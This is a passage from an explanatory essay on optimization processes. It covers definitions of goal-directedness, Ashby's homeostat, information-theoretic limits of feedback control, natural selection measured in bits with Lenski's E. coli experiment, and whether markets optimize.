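To exclude the marble, he adopted a condition from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which Okasha calls "somewhat obscure" in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). The variables that govern the system must be independent, meaning that within certain limits any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The ball in the valley described earlier fails this condition because its displacement determines the force that corrects it. At 1 meter from the lowest point, it is always pulled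 back with a force of a quarter of a newton. The heated room meets the condition because the temperature and the heater can vary separately. If someone disconnects the thermostat's wire, the room can be cold with the heater off or hot with the heater on. The two normally match only because the wire connects them.

Nagel's own example was the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning arms spreads, which reduces the supply of steam. When the governor isn't attached to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

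This idea is hard to turn into a condition that works. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several readings and finds a counterexample to each. If the condition is that at least two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature passes, since temperature and gravity are independent. If there must instead be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back to the center. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the steel pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood.

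Another reading requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. But in any system that works, the restoring forces balance the disturbing ones, so they aren't independent. Nagel replied by setting aside any balance the system itself produces, as a governor does once someone attaches it. Bedau answers that the marble then qualifies too, because if someone shatters the bowl, no restoring force counters the disturbances, so the bowl's structure must have produced the balance.

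Bedau is right that Nagel's wording covers the marble, but dismantling the thermostat differs from dismantling the bowl. The thermostat's link between error and correction is a separate part, which is also why such a small change can retarget it. Cutting the wire leaves a heater that still heats and a room that still loses warmth, and an electrician can reconnect them the other way around. The bowl's slope produces the restoring force, so shattering the bowl removes that force and leaves nothing to reconnect.

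Complex causes don't make a system goal-directed either. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs by a rubber band from another pendulum, in a chamber without gravity. An electromagnet below it runs on power from a distant waterfall, and the rubber band's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of this pendulum's motion are very indirect, but it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

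Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's behavior is of no value to anything. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its behavior would benefit the animal and be part of a goal-directed system. But suppose the owner of a remote house dies and nobody ever goes there again. The thermostat still holds the rooms at 19.5°C, but this benefits no one, so on Bedau's account it is no longer clear why the thermostat is any more goal-directed than a marble. Neither definition of optimization requires value in Bedau's sense. The target-narrowing definition requires an ordering, but nobody has to gain from it.

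Okasha also objects that a system's behavior doesn't settle what its goal is, or whether it has one. A salmon may be heading for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. Similarly, the thermostat is set to 19.5°C, but the room with the wide-open window converges on 15°C from any starting temperature and returns there if someone briefly warms it. Under the basin-of-attraction definition, 15°C is therefore the room's target. An observer has to check the dial to know that the thermostat is failing to reach 19.5°C.

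Okasha therefore thinks that if goal-directed processes share anything real, it is probably an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behavior. The dial's position is a good candidate for such a state, and the marble has nothing like it. Otherwise, he argues, we should conclude that people project goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none.

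### A machine that changes its own settings

A thermostat works only if someone has wired it the right way around. In the 1940s Ross Ashby, who later restated Sommerhoff's ideas in set theory in his journals, built the homeostat, a machine that could find workable connections by itself.

According to Strix Research's notes on Ashby's account, the homeostat has four units, each with a magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. The position of each magnet affects the forces on the others. Depending on how the connections are set, the magnets either return to the center after a push or swing off to one side. An operator can choose the settings by hand or leave them to four stepping switches, one for each unit. Each switch has 25 positions, with values that Ashby took from a published table of random numbers, so there are 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A switch moves to its next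 position only when its magnet swings too far from the center.

Ashby called a system like this ultrastable. His definition, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces, requires two feedback loops. The first runs continuously between the system and its environment, like a thermostat's. The second works much more slowly, in occasional steps, and changes the first loop's settings only when certain variables go outside their limits. It has to be slower because it takes time to find out whether each new setting is stable.

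In one experiment, which Strix Research also describes, three units form a ring. Unit 1 acts on unit 2 through a stepping switch, unit 2 acts on unit 3 through a connection that the operator sets by hand, and unit 3 always pushes unit 1 in the direction opposite to unit 3's own movement. The ring is stable only if a push on unit 1 comes back as a push in the opposite direction. Suppose the ring starts out stable, with unit 2 moving the same way as unit 1 and unit 3 the same way as unit 2. The operator then reverses the connection between units 2 and 3. A push on unit 1 now comes back in the same direction, and the units' magnets swing farther and farther until the stepping switch moves. The switch keeps moving until it happens on a setting that also reverses the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, which makes the ring stable again.

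A heating system built this way could recover from the electrician's mistake. If the temperature went outside 15°C to 25°C, a stepping switch would try other connections between the sensor and the heater until one brought the room back into that range and kept it there.

In lecture slides on the homeostat, Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes two types of disturbance. An ordinary regulator copes with the first type, such as a push on a magnet. An ultrastable system also copes with the second type, such as a reversed connection, by reorganizing itself. One could call this a very limited kind of learning. The machine doesn't record which settings worked before, so if the operator restores the original connection, it has to search again.

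Both definitions apply to the homeostat fairly easily. Suppose one setting in 16 is stable and each step is effectively a random draw. The search then takes 16 tries on average, and a stable setting scores 4 bits against a baseline of a single random setting. If only one of the 390,625 combinations were stable, finding it would score 18.6 bits. The homeostat narrows the outcomes by trial and rejection, as the pump does, but its trials take time and the magnets swing about during them. Once the machine has a stable setting, the magnets move back to the center step by step, as the ball moves to the bottom of the valley. Because a new disturbance restarts the search, the set of stable settings is also a target with a wide basin.

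The homeostat stops at the first setting that keeps its magnets within their limits, rather than searching for the best one. An ordering that describes it therefore needs only two ranks, within limits and outside them. The homeostat also partly fits Kosoy's account of agency, since it reaches its target under many different wirings without advance information about which one it will encounter. But it doesn't represent possible futures or compare plans, so it is not an agent in the sense used here.

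### How much can a measurement narrow?

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a number on what feedback contributes. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a state that is certain. Control is open-loop if the controller's action doesn't depend on the system's state, like a heater that runs at constant power. It is closed-loop if the controller first gathers information about the state. The amount gathered is the mutual information I(X;C) between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is how many bits of uncertainty about X disappear for someone who learns C. Their result is that

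ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where each ΔH is a reduction in the system's entropy. Feedback can beat the best open-loop control by at most the number of bits that the controller has gathered.

In the simplest example, the system is a single switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. The controller can either leave the switch alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't read the switch first, both positions remain equally likely whichever action it takes, so ΔH_open is 0. If it reads the switch and flips it only when it is at 1, the switch always ends up at 0. The controller has then gathered 1 bit of information and removed 1 bit of entropy, which is exactly the limit.

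A less reliable sensor reduces the gain. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits of information. The switch then ends up in state 1 in 10% of cases, which leaves it with 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has therefore removed 0.53 bits of entropy, which again equals the information it gathered.

A third action could push the switch to 0 from either position, which would remove the whole bit without any measurement. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the controller needed information in the first case only because leaving and flipping are non-dissipative, meaning they never send two different states to the same one. A dissipative action merges states, so it can narrow a system's possible states without measuring it. Flipping leaves the bit in the controller's memory, as with Maxwell's demon, while pushing sends it into the surroundings as heat.

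The opposite case is a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties grow by themselves. If every available action at least doubles the range of possible states at each step, a controller that takes no measurements can only increase the uncertainty. A controller has to gather at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

The longer paper *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* says that "the best open-loop control" in the bound means the best over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a marker is equally likely to be on any of four squares, which is 2 bits of entropy. Action A moves it from squares 1 and 2 to square 1, from 3 to 2, and from 4 to 3. Action B moves it from squares 3 and 4 to square 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 3. Either action alone leaves 1.5 bits, so it removes half a bit. But a controller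 that learns which half of the board the marker is on can use A for the first half and B for the second, so the marker always ends on square 1. With one bit of information, the controller removes 1.5 more bits of entropy than either action alone. The bound still holds because A would remove a full bit if the marker were equally likely to start on square 1 or 2, and adding the controller's one bit of information gives a limit of 2 bits.

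The bound also covers only a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes clear in restating it. A thermostat's switch is either open or closed, so one reading supplies at most 1 bit. The thermostat can still narrow the room's temperature by 4.3 bits because it acts repeatedly.

The room shows both ways of narrowing. Suppose it is 5°C outdoors and the room, which is unheated, is equally likely to be at any temperature from 0°C to 20°C. After 15 hours, it is between 4.75°C and 5.75°C. The range has shrunk from 20 degrees to 1, a reduction of 4.3 bits, and no part of the room has measured anything. Heat exchange with the outdoors brought the different starting temperatures together, as gravity and friction do for the ball.

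Heat loss can't remove uncertainty about the weather, because an unheated room takes on the outdoor temperature. Heating at a constant rate doesn't help either, as the earlier calculation showed. The thermostat removes this uncertainty from the room by transferring it to the heater, which runs 78% of the time at 0°C outdoors and 38% at 10°C. Someone could still estimate the weather from the electricity bill, but not from the room's temperature.

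So the target-narrowing formula gives 4.3 bits whether the narrowing comes from dissipation or from measurement. Touchette and Lloyd's analysis separates the two, but only after we divide the system into a controller and a thing controlled. For the ball, the natural candidate for a controller is the ground, which carries no information about the ball because its shape is the same wherever the ball is. The thermostat's strip does carry information about the room, because it bends differently at different temperatures. If we instead treat the strip, the heater and the air as one system, as Flint does, there is no separate controller to gather information, and the room with its thermostat is another system that settles into a small set of states.

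## Evolution by natural selection

Natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass their differences on, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Unlike with a thermostat, nobody built it or set a target for it. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky calls it an "accidental optimization process" that started one day in a tidal pool. On his account, an implicit preference for more efficient replicators defines its targets. He adds that neither evolution nor human beings have consistent preferences, so calling either one an optimization process is an approximation.

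Natural selection keeps partial successes, whereas the outcome pump needed time travel because each of its runs started from nothing. *Biological constraints as norms in evolution* describes a computer program that the biologist Richard Dawkins used to illustrate the difference. The program copies a random string of letters many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to a target phrase, and repeats the process with that copy. Dawkins's target was a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, which a random string of letters and spaces would match about once in 10^40 attempts. A match scores 133 bits, far more than the breakable pump could achieve, yet one of his runs reached the target in only 43 generations.

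But the program contains the phrase and compares every copy with it, whereas nothing in a wood contains a description of a moth that matches the bark. Moths come to match it because birds eat the ones they can see and the others breed.

### Bits in a gene pool

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura defined the amount of genetic information as the negative logarithm of its probability of occurring by chance. Yudkowsky used almost the same formula 47 years later.

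Suppose 1% of a population carries some variant of a gene. If the variant makes no difference to reproduction, it may still take over through genetic drift, in which variants become more or less common by chance. Every copy of the gene in the distant future will descend from a single copy that exists today, and each of today's copies is equally likely to be that one, so the variant has a 1% chance of taking over. If selection makes the takeover practically certain, the result scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

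Selection gains these bits through deaths or lost births. Let x be the variant's share of the population and s its advantage in growth rate. The population's average growth rate falls short of the best available by s(1 − x), while the variant's share rises at the rate sx(1 − x). Dividing the shortfall by the rate of rise gives 1/x. Adding up 1/x from a share of 1% to 100% gives a total shortfall of ln 100, or about 4.6, which is the same for weak and strong selection because s cancels. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits this result to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and credits Kimura with noticing that the total shortfall equals the information gained. Dividing 4.6 by ln 2 converts it to the same 6.6 bits.

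In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), Kimura put the substitution load at 0.199 per generation, which gives about 0.29 bits. He estimated that selection had added roughly 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago. The load figure, and therefore the estimate, depends on his hypothesis that evolution tends to adjust mutation rates and other genetic parameters to keep the total load low.

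### What would have happened without selection?

If the baseline is a random jumble of atoms, as in Yudkowsky's Corolla example, a cat gets an enormous score, but much of that score is unrelated to selection among cats. A better baseline is a population that mutates, reproduces and drifts as before, but in which no variant affects the number of offspring.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use this baseline. Let φ(u) be the probability that a population without selection ends up in state u, and ψ(u) the probability with selection. The information due to selection is

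D = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u))

DNA has four letters. If all four are equally likely at every site without selection, and selection makes one letter certain at each of n sites, then D is 2n bits. The other sites remain random, so they would probably differ if evolution ran again under identical conditions. D therefore also describes how repeatable evolution is.

Luck lowers the figure a great deal. A useful variant that starts as a single copy among 100 individuals and is certain to take over gives 6.6 bits, as before. But a lone copy with a 10% advantage usually disappears within a few generations. The advantage raises its chance of taking over from 1% to only about 18%, which amounts to about half a bit.

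Selection can also shape a population without controlling any single gene. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes. Each gene had a good variant, which raised fitness by 1%, and a bad one. Mutation constantly changed variants in both directions, and mating shuffled them. Selection gave each gene only 0.088 bits, equivalent to raising the good variant's frequency from 50% to about 67%, but this came to 88 bits across all the genes. Without selection, so many good variants would almost never occur together.

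D has no ordering, so it measures how much selection changes the outcome but not whether the change is an improvement. A breeder who always kept the feeblest animals could produce just as many bits as one who kept the strongest. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, propose a measure that includes fitness. If there are Ω possible types of organism and Q of them are at least as fit as the one in question, its score is approximately

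log₂(Ω/Q)

This is Yudkowsky's optimization power with fitness as the ordering and every type equally likely in the baseline.

Peck and Waxman object that measures like D can exceed log₂ Ω, the most information that a choice among Ω types can hold. Suppose a gene has two variants, and copying errors favor the harmful one so heavily that, without selection, the useful one would be present only once in 1,000 times. Making the useful variant certain gives D a value of 10 bits, although a choice between two variants can hold at most one. The objection is reasonable if D is meant to measure information, but 10 bits is the right value for optimization because the outcome would have been that improbable without selection.

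### A genome full of local peaks

Peck and Waxman also show that a population can look perfectly adapted when selection has done very little. In their model, a population starts with a random genome and adopts single-letter mutations that raise its fitness until no such mutations remain. The genome in their example has 5 million letters.

If each letter affects fitness independently, selection eventually corrects about three quarters of the letters and reaches the best possible genome, which scores 10 million bits. At the other extreme, changing any letter alters the effect of every other letter, and the population stops at a local peak close to where it started, after about 17 improvements. Any single change would then make the genome worse, so counting the letters that selection protects would still give 10 million bits, even though nearly all of those letters are unchanged from the random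 starting genome.

Peck and Waxman's measure gives a much smaller number. A local peak is fitter than its 15 million one-letter neighbors, which typically puts it in about the top fifteen-millionth of all genomes, or roughly 24 bits. Flint's definition gives a matching result if the target set contains all the local peaks, since only about one genome in 15 million is a peak. As with the valley with several dips, the starting point determines which peak the population reaches. Real genomes lie between these extremes.

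### Is one bit per generation the limit?

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that selection is very slow. If two parents have 16 children and only two of the children breed, selection has kept one in eight, which is 3 bits. He estimated that selection in mammals produces about 1 bit per generation for the whole gene pool. Since mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million, he concluded that selection could protect at most 10^8 letters, or 25 megabytes, against copying errors.

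Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check this, and it gave a different answer. In another programmer's version, the amount of information that selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note telling readers not to cite his calculation. Hledík and colleagues report the same inverse-square relation for large populations in which selection on each gene is weak. They also prove a limit on how fast information can accumulate, which is higher than the earlier limits by a factor of the population size. A population can approach this limit only when selection on each gene is weak.

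The biologist Robert Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, accepts that his 1995 argument for a limit of about one bit per generation was not rigorous and that such results depend on the model of fitness. He still considers the model behind the physicist David MacKay's much faster estimate too unrealistic to apply to any living species. The two disagree about how efficient selection is, but both accept that it narrows outcomes. Even a process that gains only a tenth of a bit per generation gains 100,000 bits in a million generations.

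### A useful variant takes over

For Flint's definition, a convenient state space is the set of possible shares of each variant in a population. The standard model of how these shares change is the replicator equation, which *Rock-Paper-Scissors, Differential Games and Biological Diversity* (2017) traces to work by the geneticist Ronald Fisher in the 1930s:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of variant i, fᵢ is its fitness (in this equation, its growth rate), and f̄ is the population's average fitness. A variant's share rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly. The equation leaves out mutation and drift.

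Suppose one variant leaves 10% more offspring per generation than its only rival. Its odds, meaning its share divided by its rival's, then grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. For its share to rise from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 99% (odds of 99 to 1), the odds must grow by a factor of 99², or 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96.4 generations, so the variant passes 99% in the 97th. It passes 50% about halfway through.

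If an accident then cuts the variant's share to 10%, it takes another 72 generations to return to 99%. The basin is every share above zero, and the target is a share close to 100%. If the accident removes every copy, only a new mutation can bring the variant back. In a finite population, the edge of the basin is also blurred, because a variant reduced to a few copies may disappear by chance.

A change in the surroundings can give a population a different target, even though selection still works the same way. In the nineteenth century, soot blackened the trees around Manchester, and the dark form of the peppered moth, rare in 1848, made up nearly all of the local population by the 1890s. After clean-air laws let the bark grow pale again, the dark form became rare.

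### Why average fitness can only rise, if fitness is constant

When each variant's fitness is constant, the average fitness f̄ = Σ xᵢfᵢ changes at the rate

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢxᵢ′ = Σ xᵢfᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Σ xᵢfᵢ² − f̄²

The last expression is the variance of fitness in the population. A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when every remaining variant is equally fit. Average fitness is therefore a Lyapunov function, although it rises over time while the rolling ball's energy falls. In the example with a 10% advantage, average fitness rises about 25 times as fast when the two variants are equally common as when the better one makes up 1% of the population, because fitness varies more in an even mix.

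This is a simple version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) warns that "theorem" is misleading for the general claim that a species' average fitness does not fall. The book treats that claim as an extra postulate. The claim fails in many models where a variant's fitness depends on which other variants are common.

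### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a population contains three types, rock, paper and scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. Individuals meet at random, and each meeting adds 1 to the winner's growth rate and subtracts 1 from the loser's. The growth rate of rock is then the share of scissors minus the share of paper, and the other two growth rates follow the same pattern.

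When rock is common, paper spreads. Once paper is common, scissors spread, and then rock returns. No type is the fittest overall, because each one's success helps another replace it.

*Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (2010) notes that the product of the three shares stays constant. The logarithm of that product changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three growth rates, measured against the average. This sum is zero because each share appears in it once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the average is zero. A population with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% has a product of 0.03 and moves around a closed loop of states with the same product. If a disturbance changes the product to 0.02, the population moves to a wider loop and stays there, just as the frictionless ball keeps whatever swing someone gives it.

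Average fitness stays at zero throughout the loop, even though the types differ in fitness. At shares of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, their growth rates are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the variance is 0.04. The growth of the fitter types would raise average fitness at that rate if each type's growth rate stayed constant. But as paper spreads, it makes conditions worse for rock and for itself and better for scissors. Together, these changes lower average fitness at exactly the same rate, which cancels the increase.

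Under the target-narrowing definition, the relation "beats" can't serve as the ordering because it is circular. We could rank the states another way, such as by the share of rock, but the population would move up that ranking for part of each cycle and down it for the rest. The population doesn't meet Flint's definition either, because it doesn't return to a smaller set of states.

A slight change in the rules alters this result. If a win adds more than a loss takes away, the product rises and the population spirals in to equal shares of one third, which are then a proper target. If a loss takes away more than a win adds, the population spirals outward until one type is almost gone. *Polymorphism in rapidly-changing cyclic environment* (2019) points out that results for the exactly balanced case often no longer hold after small changes to the model. The perfect loop is therefore a borderline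 case, and few real populations should follow one exactly.

Natural selection can favor each of several traits in turn. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, yellow males sneak past orange ones to mate, and blue males guard their mates against yellow ones. Sinervo and Lively found in *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996) that each color became common in turn over six years.

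*Extinction scenarios in evolutionary processes* (2019) shows that a very general class of models has another quantity that never falls, the average of a suitable "reproductive fitness" function. But this follows from a theorem about all continuous dynamical systems, so it isn't specific to selection. For the perfect loops, the only such function has the same value everywhere.

### Does selection maximize fitness?

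Biologists have disagreed for decades about what remains of Fisher's idea. In 1972 the American population geneticist George Price argued that Fisher had meant only the part of the change that comes directly from selection, with the environment held constant, and that other variants count as part of the environment. On this reading the theorem is true even for rock-paper-scissors, where the direct part is the rise of 0.04, but it doesn't imply that average fitness will rise.

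Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, defends a different kind of maximization. In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), he connects equations for gene frequencies with the mathematics of a decision-maker who chooses the best available strategy. One of his results is that if every organism behaves optimally, selection changes no gene frequencies and no possible mutant could spread. Another is that if both of these conditions hold, every organism behaves optimally. Grafen thinks results like these justify biologists in studying animals as if they were trying to maximize their fitness.

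The philosopher Jonathan Birch replies in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that neither Price's reading nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant maximization principle. He separates claims about where a population comes to rest from claims about which way it moves, and claims about average fitness from claims about individual organisms. Grafen's results connect optimal behavior with a kind of equilibrium, but they don't show that selection will take a population to that equilibrium. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under particular conditions and checking whether those conditions held when a given trait evolved.

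Two examples support his caution. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do better than people with none, while two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose the relative fitnesses are 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two. Selection then keeps the variant at about 11% of the gene pool. That frequency gives the highest average fitness possible under random mating, but only about 20% of people have the fittest combination. The combination can't spread to everyone, because when both parents have it, on average half their children don't.

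In the other example, some bacteria, the cooperators, release a nutrient that helps all their neighbors. Suppose cooperators grow at a rate of 1 + x and freeloaders at 1.1 + x, where x is the cooperators' share of the population. Freeloaders always grow faster, so they take over from any mixed starting point and recover from any setback short of extinction. But average fitness is 1.1 + 0.9x, so it falls from almost 2 to 1.1 as freeloaders spread.

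The population of freeloaders meets Flint's definition because its basin and target set don't depend on whether anything improves. Its optimization power is close to zero if the ordering is average fitness and high if the ordering is the share of freeloaders. Birch's criticism therefore shows that we can't assume selection maximizes fitness, but not that selection fails to optimize under either definition. Anyone who calls selection an optimizer has to say which ordering or target they mean.

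### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. Each lived in a flask with a little glucose. Every day a researcher moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask, without choosing which bacteria to move. There the population grew a hundredfold over between six and seven generations and used up the glucose. Researchers froze samples every 500 generations so that they could later revive the ancestor and let it compete with its descendants.

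All twelve populations became fitter, and all twelve lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that their flasks didn't contain. Even if each population without selection was as likely to gain fitness as to lose it, twelve gains out of twelve score 12 bits. This baseline overstates the chance of a gain, since far more mutations do harm than good.

*Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) reports that after 50,000 generations, bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition. The researchers fitted two curves to the fitness measurements, one that levels off at a maximum and a power law, which rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. The power law fitted better. When both curves were fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately and the other curve's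 predictions were too low.

This creates a problem for the basin-of-attraction definition, because a population that never stops improving has no obvious target set. We could choose a threshold, such as "at least 50% fitter than the ancestor". All twelve populations reached it or came close, and if someone mixed the ancestor back into a flask, the evolved population would outcompete it again. But any other threshold would work as well, and we can't use the data to choose between them.

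A target must exist in principle if the environment is constant, fitness depends only on the genome and genomes have a limited length, because only finitely many genomes are then possible and at least one has the highest fitness. The power law would have to fail before fitness reached that maximum. However, it predicts a fitness of about 4.7 times the ancestor's after 2.5 billion generations, so the bacteria may be far from the maximum. For a process this slow, asking whether it reliably moves up an ordering is more informative than asking where it will stop.

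### Would it happen the same way again?

The twelve flasks are also evidence against a single target. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start but *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages. Some of the restarted populations evolved the ability again, all of them from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made the new one possible or useful.

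The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that replaying the history of life from the beginning would produce very different creatures. Another paleontologist, Simon Conway Morris, argued that lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions. For example, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. On each of the four largest Caribbean islands, anole lizards have independently evolved short-legged forms that live on twigs and long-legged forms that live low on tree trunks.

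These examples conflict less than they seem to, because they describe life at different levels of detail. In *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012), Tenaillon and colleagues raised 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2°C for 2,000 generations and sequenced one genome from each. They found 1,331 mutations. Few populations shared exactly the same mutations, but the mutations repeatedly fell in the same genes and groups of genes. The populations therefore spread out to many places in a state space that lists every DNA letter, but converged on a few in one that lists only which functions changed.

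Convergence is also weaker evidence for a wide basin than it appears, because the lineages in these examples started close together compared with the full range of possible organisms. Octopuses and vertebrates inherited some of the same genes for building light-sensitive cells, and the Caribbean anoles are close relatives that began with similar bodies.

### The whole history of life

An online proposal applies Flint's definition to a whole planet. The state space is every arrangement of the planet's matter, the basin is every arrangement that includes a living thing, and the target is every arrangement in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. If predators become too good at hunting, they eat all their prey and die out, and the species that survive are in balance. The proposal allows for many different balances, like the dips in an uneven valley, and doesn't claim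 that any is best.

Its main weakness is that it describes a process other than natural selection. The numbers of foxes and rabbits can stabilize even if all the foxes are genetically identical and so are all the rabbits. Selection needs heritable differences, and these can just as easily upset a balance, for example when a mutation makes the foxes faster. The target is also so loosely defined that it includes any living world that stops changing, and nobody has shown that such worlds are a small part of the basin or that life tends to reach one. The record so far is evidence against such a tendency. More than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct, and after each mass extinction different groups took over instead of the old ones coming back.

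A single population in a steady environment is therefore a much better candidate for an optimizing system than the history of life, for which nobody has identified a target set. The example of the variant with a 10% advantage has a clear basin and target, and the populations in Lenski's flasks at least evolve in a clear direction.

The target-narrowing definition is easier to apply to the long run, because we can score each lineage against its own environment and against a version of itself without selection. Kimura's total of 10^8 bits is a sum of this kind. But such a sum can include opposite changes. Fish that colonize dark caves lose the eyes that selection had refined in their ancestors, and both changes count as gains. The ordering can also change suddenly. The dinosaurs alive just before the asteroid struck 66 million years ago were among the fittest types for their environment. A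 few days later their genomes were the same, but by Peck and Waxman's measure they had lost many of their bits.

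## Markets

Unlike a ball or a gene pool, a market has agents inside it, so the traders may do all the optimizing while the market only adds it up. *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, opens with a version of this doubt, the view that markets merely organize human intelligence. The opening post replies that one optimization process can use another and still be distinct from it, and suggests testing whether the process could work without the other one. Evolution passes this test because it doesn't need intelligent organisms.

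One respondent rejects the test, arguing that a system is a market only if its participants have preferences and try to satisfy them within a budget. He or she still counts markets as optimization processes, because the system as a whole produces "highly nonrandom outcomes" that are not a simple property of any trader. Economists have since run markets whose traders choose at random, which is close to the proposed test.

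Another participant asked what markets maximize. There are at least three candidates, and a market can reach one without reaching the others: a clearing price, at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer; an efficient allocation, which leaves no opportunity for mutual gain unused; and whatever society wants.

### Which allocation is better?

The main reason to think markets optimize is the first welfare theorem. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given and buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, and total demand for each good equals supply. By the theorem, the resulting allocation is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

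To prove this, suppose another way of sharing out the same goods made Alice better off and nobody worse off. Alice couldn't have afforded her new bundle at the equilibrium prices, or she would have bought it. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and spent the change on something more. The new bundles therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so the totals must be equal, which is a contradiction.

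The theorem assumes that people always want more of something, that nobody can influence prices, and that people care only about their own goods. The reply in the LessWrong thread lists further conditions, such as convex preferences, which help ensure that an equilibrium exists but aren't needed to prove efficiency.

The target-narrowing definition is hard to apply to Pareto efficiency because the definition's formula needs an ordering that covers every pair of outcomes, and the Pareto ranking leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose two people share ten whole loaves, each wants as much bread as possible, and some loaves may go to waste. Of the 66 possible outcomes, the 11 that waste nothing are all Pareto efficient, including the two where one person gets all ten loaves. The Pareto ranking puts five loaves each above four loaves each, but it doesn't rank giving one person all ten loaves against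 either of those outcomes.

To calculate a score, we have to add an ordering that settles such cases. If all 66 outcomes are equally likely in the baseline and we rank them by the number of loaves eaten, a ten-and-none split and an even split both score 2.6 bits. If we rank them by the smaller of the two shares, the even split scores 6 bits and the ten-and-none split scores 0. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either ordering. It also doesn't require the market to do anything, because if one person owns all ten loaves at the start, that allocation is already an equilibrium.

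Economists who run market experiments usually rank outcomes by total surplus. The surplus from a sale is the most the buyer would have paid minus the least the seller would have accepted. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five buyers who value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers who will accept no less than 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Total surplus reaches its maximum of 15 when the three highest-value buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers and no one else trades.

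If we pair buyers with sellers at random and let each pair trade if neither side would lose, 12 of the 120 possible pairings yield the full 15. An efficient market therefore scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, against this baseline. The random pairings yield at least 5 and on average 11, which is 73% of the maximum, so a market with an efficiency of 90% is only about 17 percentage points above the random average.

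Total surplus ranks every pair of outcomes, but it gives each dollar of gain the same weight, whoever receives it. Satisfying a rich buyer's whim can therefore rank above feeding a poor buyer, if the rich buyer will pay more.

### Does a market have preferences of its own?

John Wentworth, who raised the case of the one-step solver, argues that in general we can't infer the missing ordering from the market's behavior the way we might infer a person's preferences from what she buys. A group of trading agents, he says, need not behave like a single agent.

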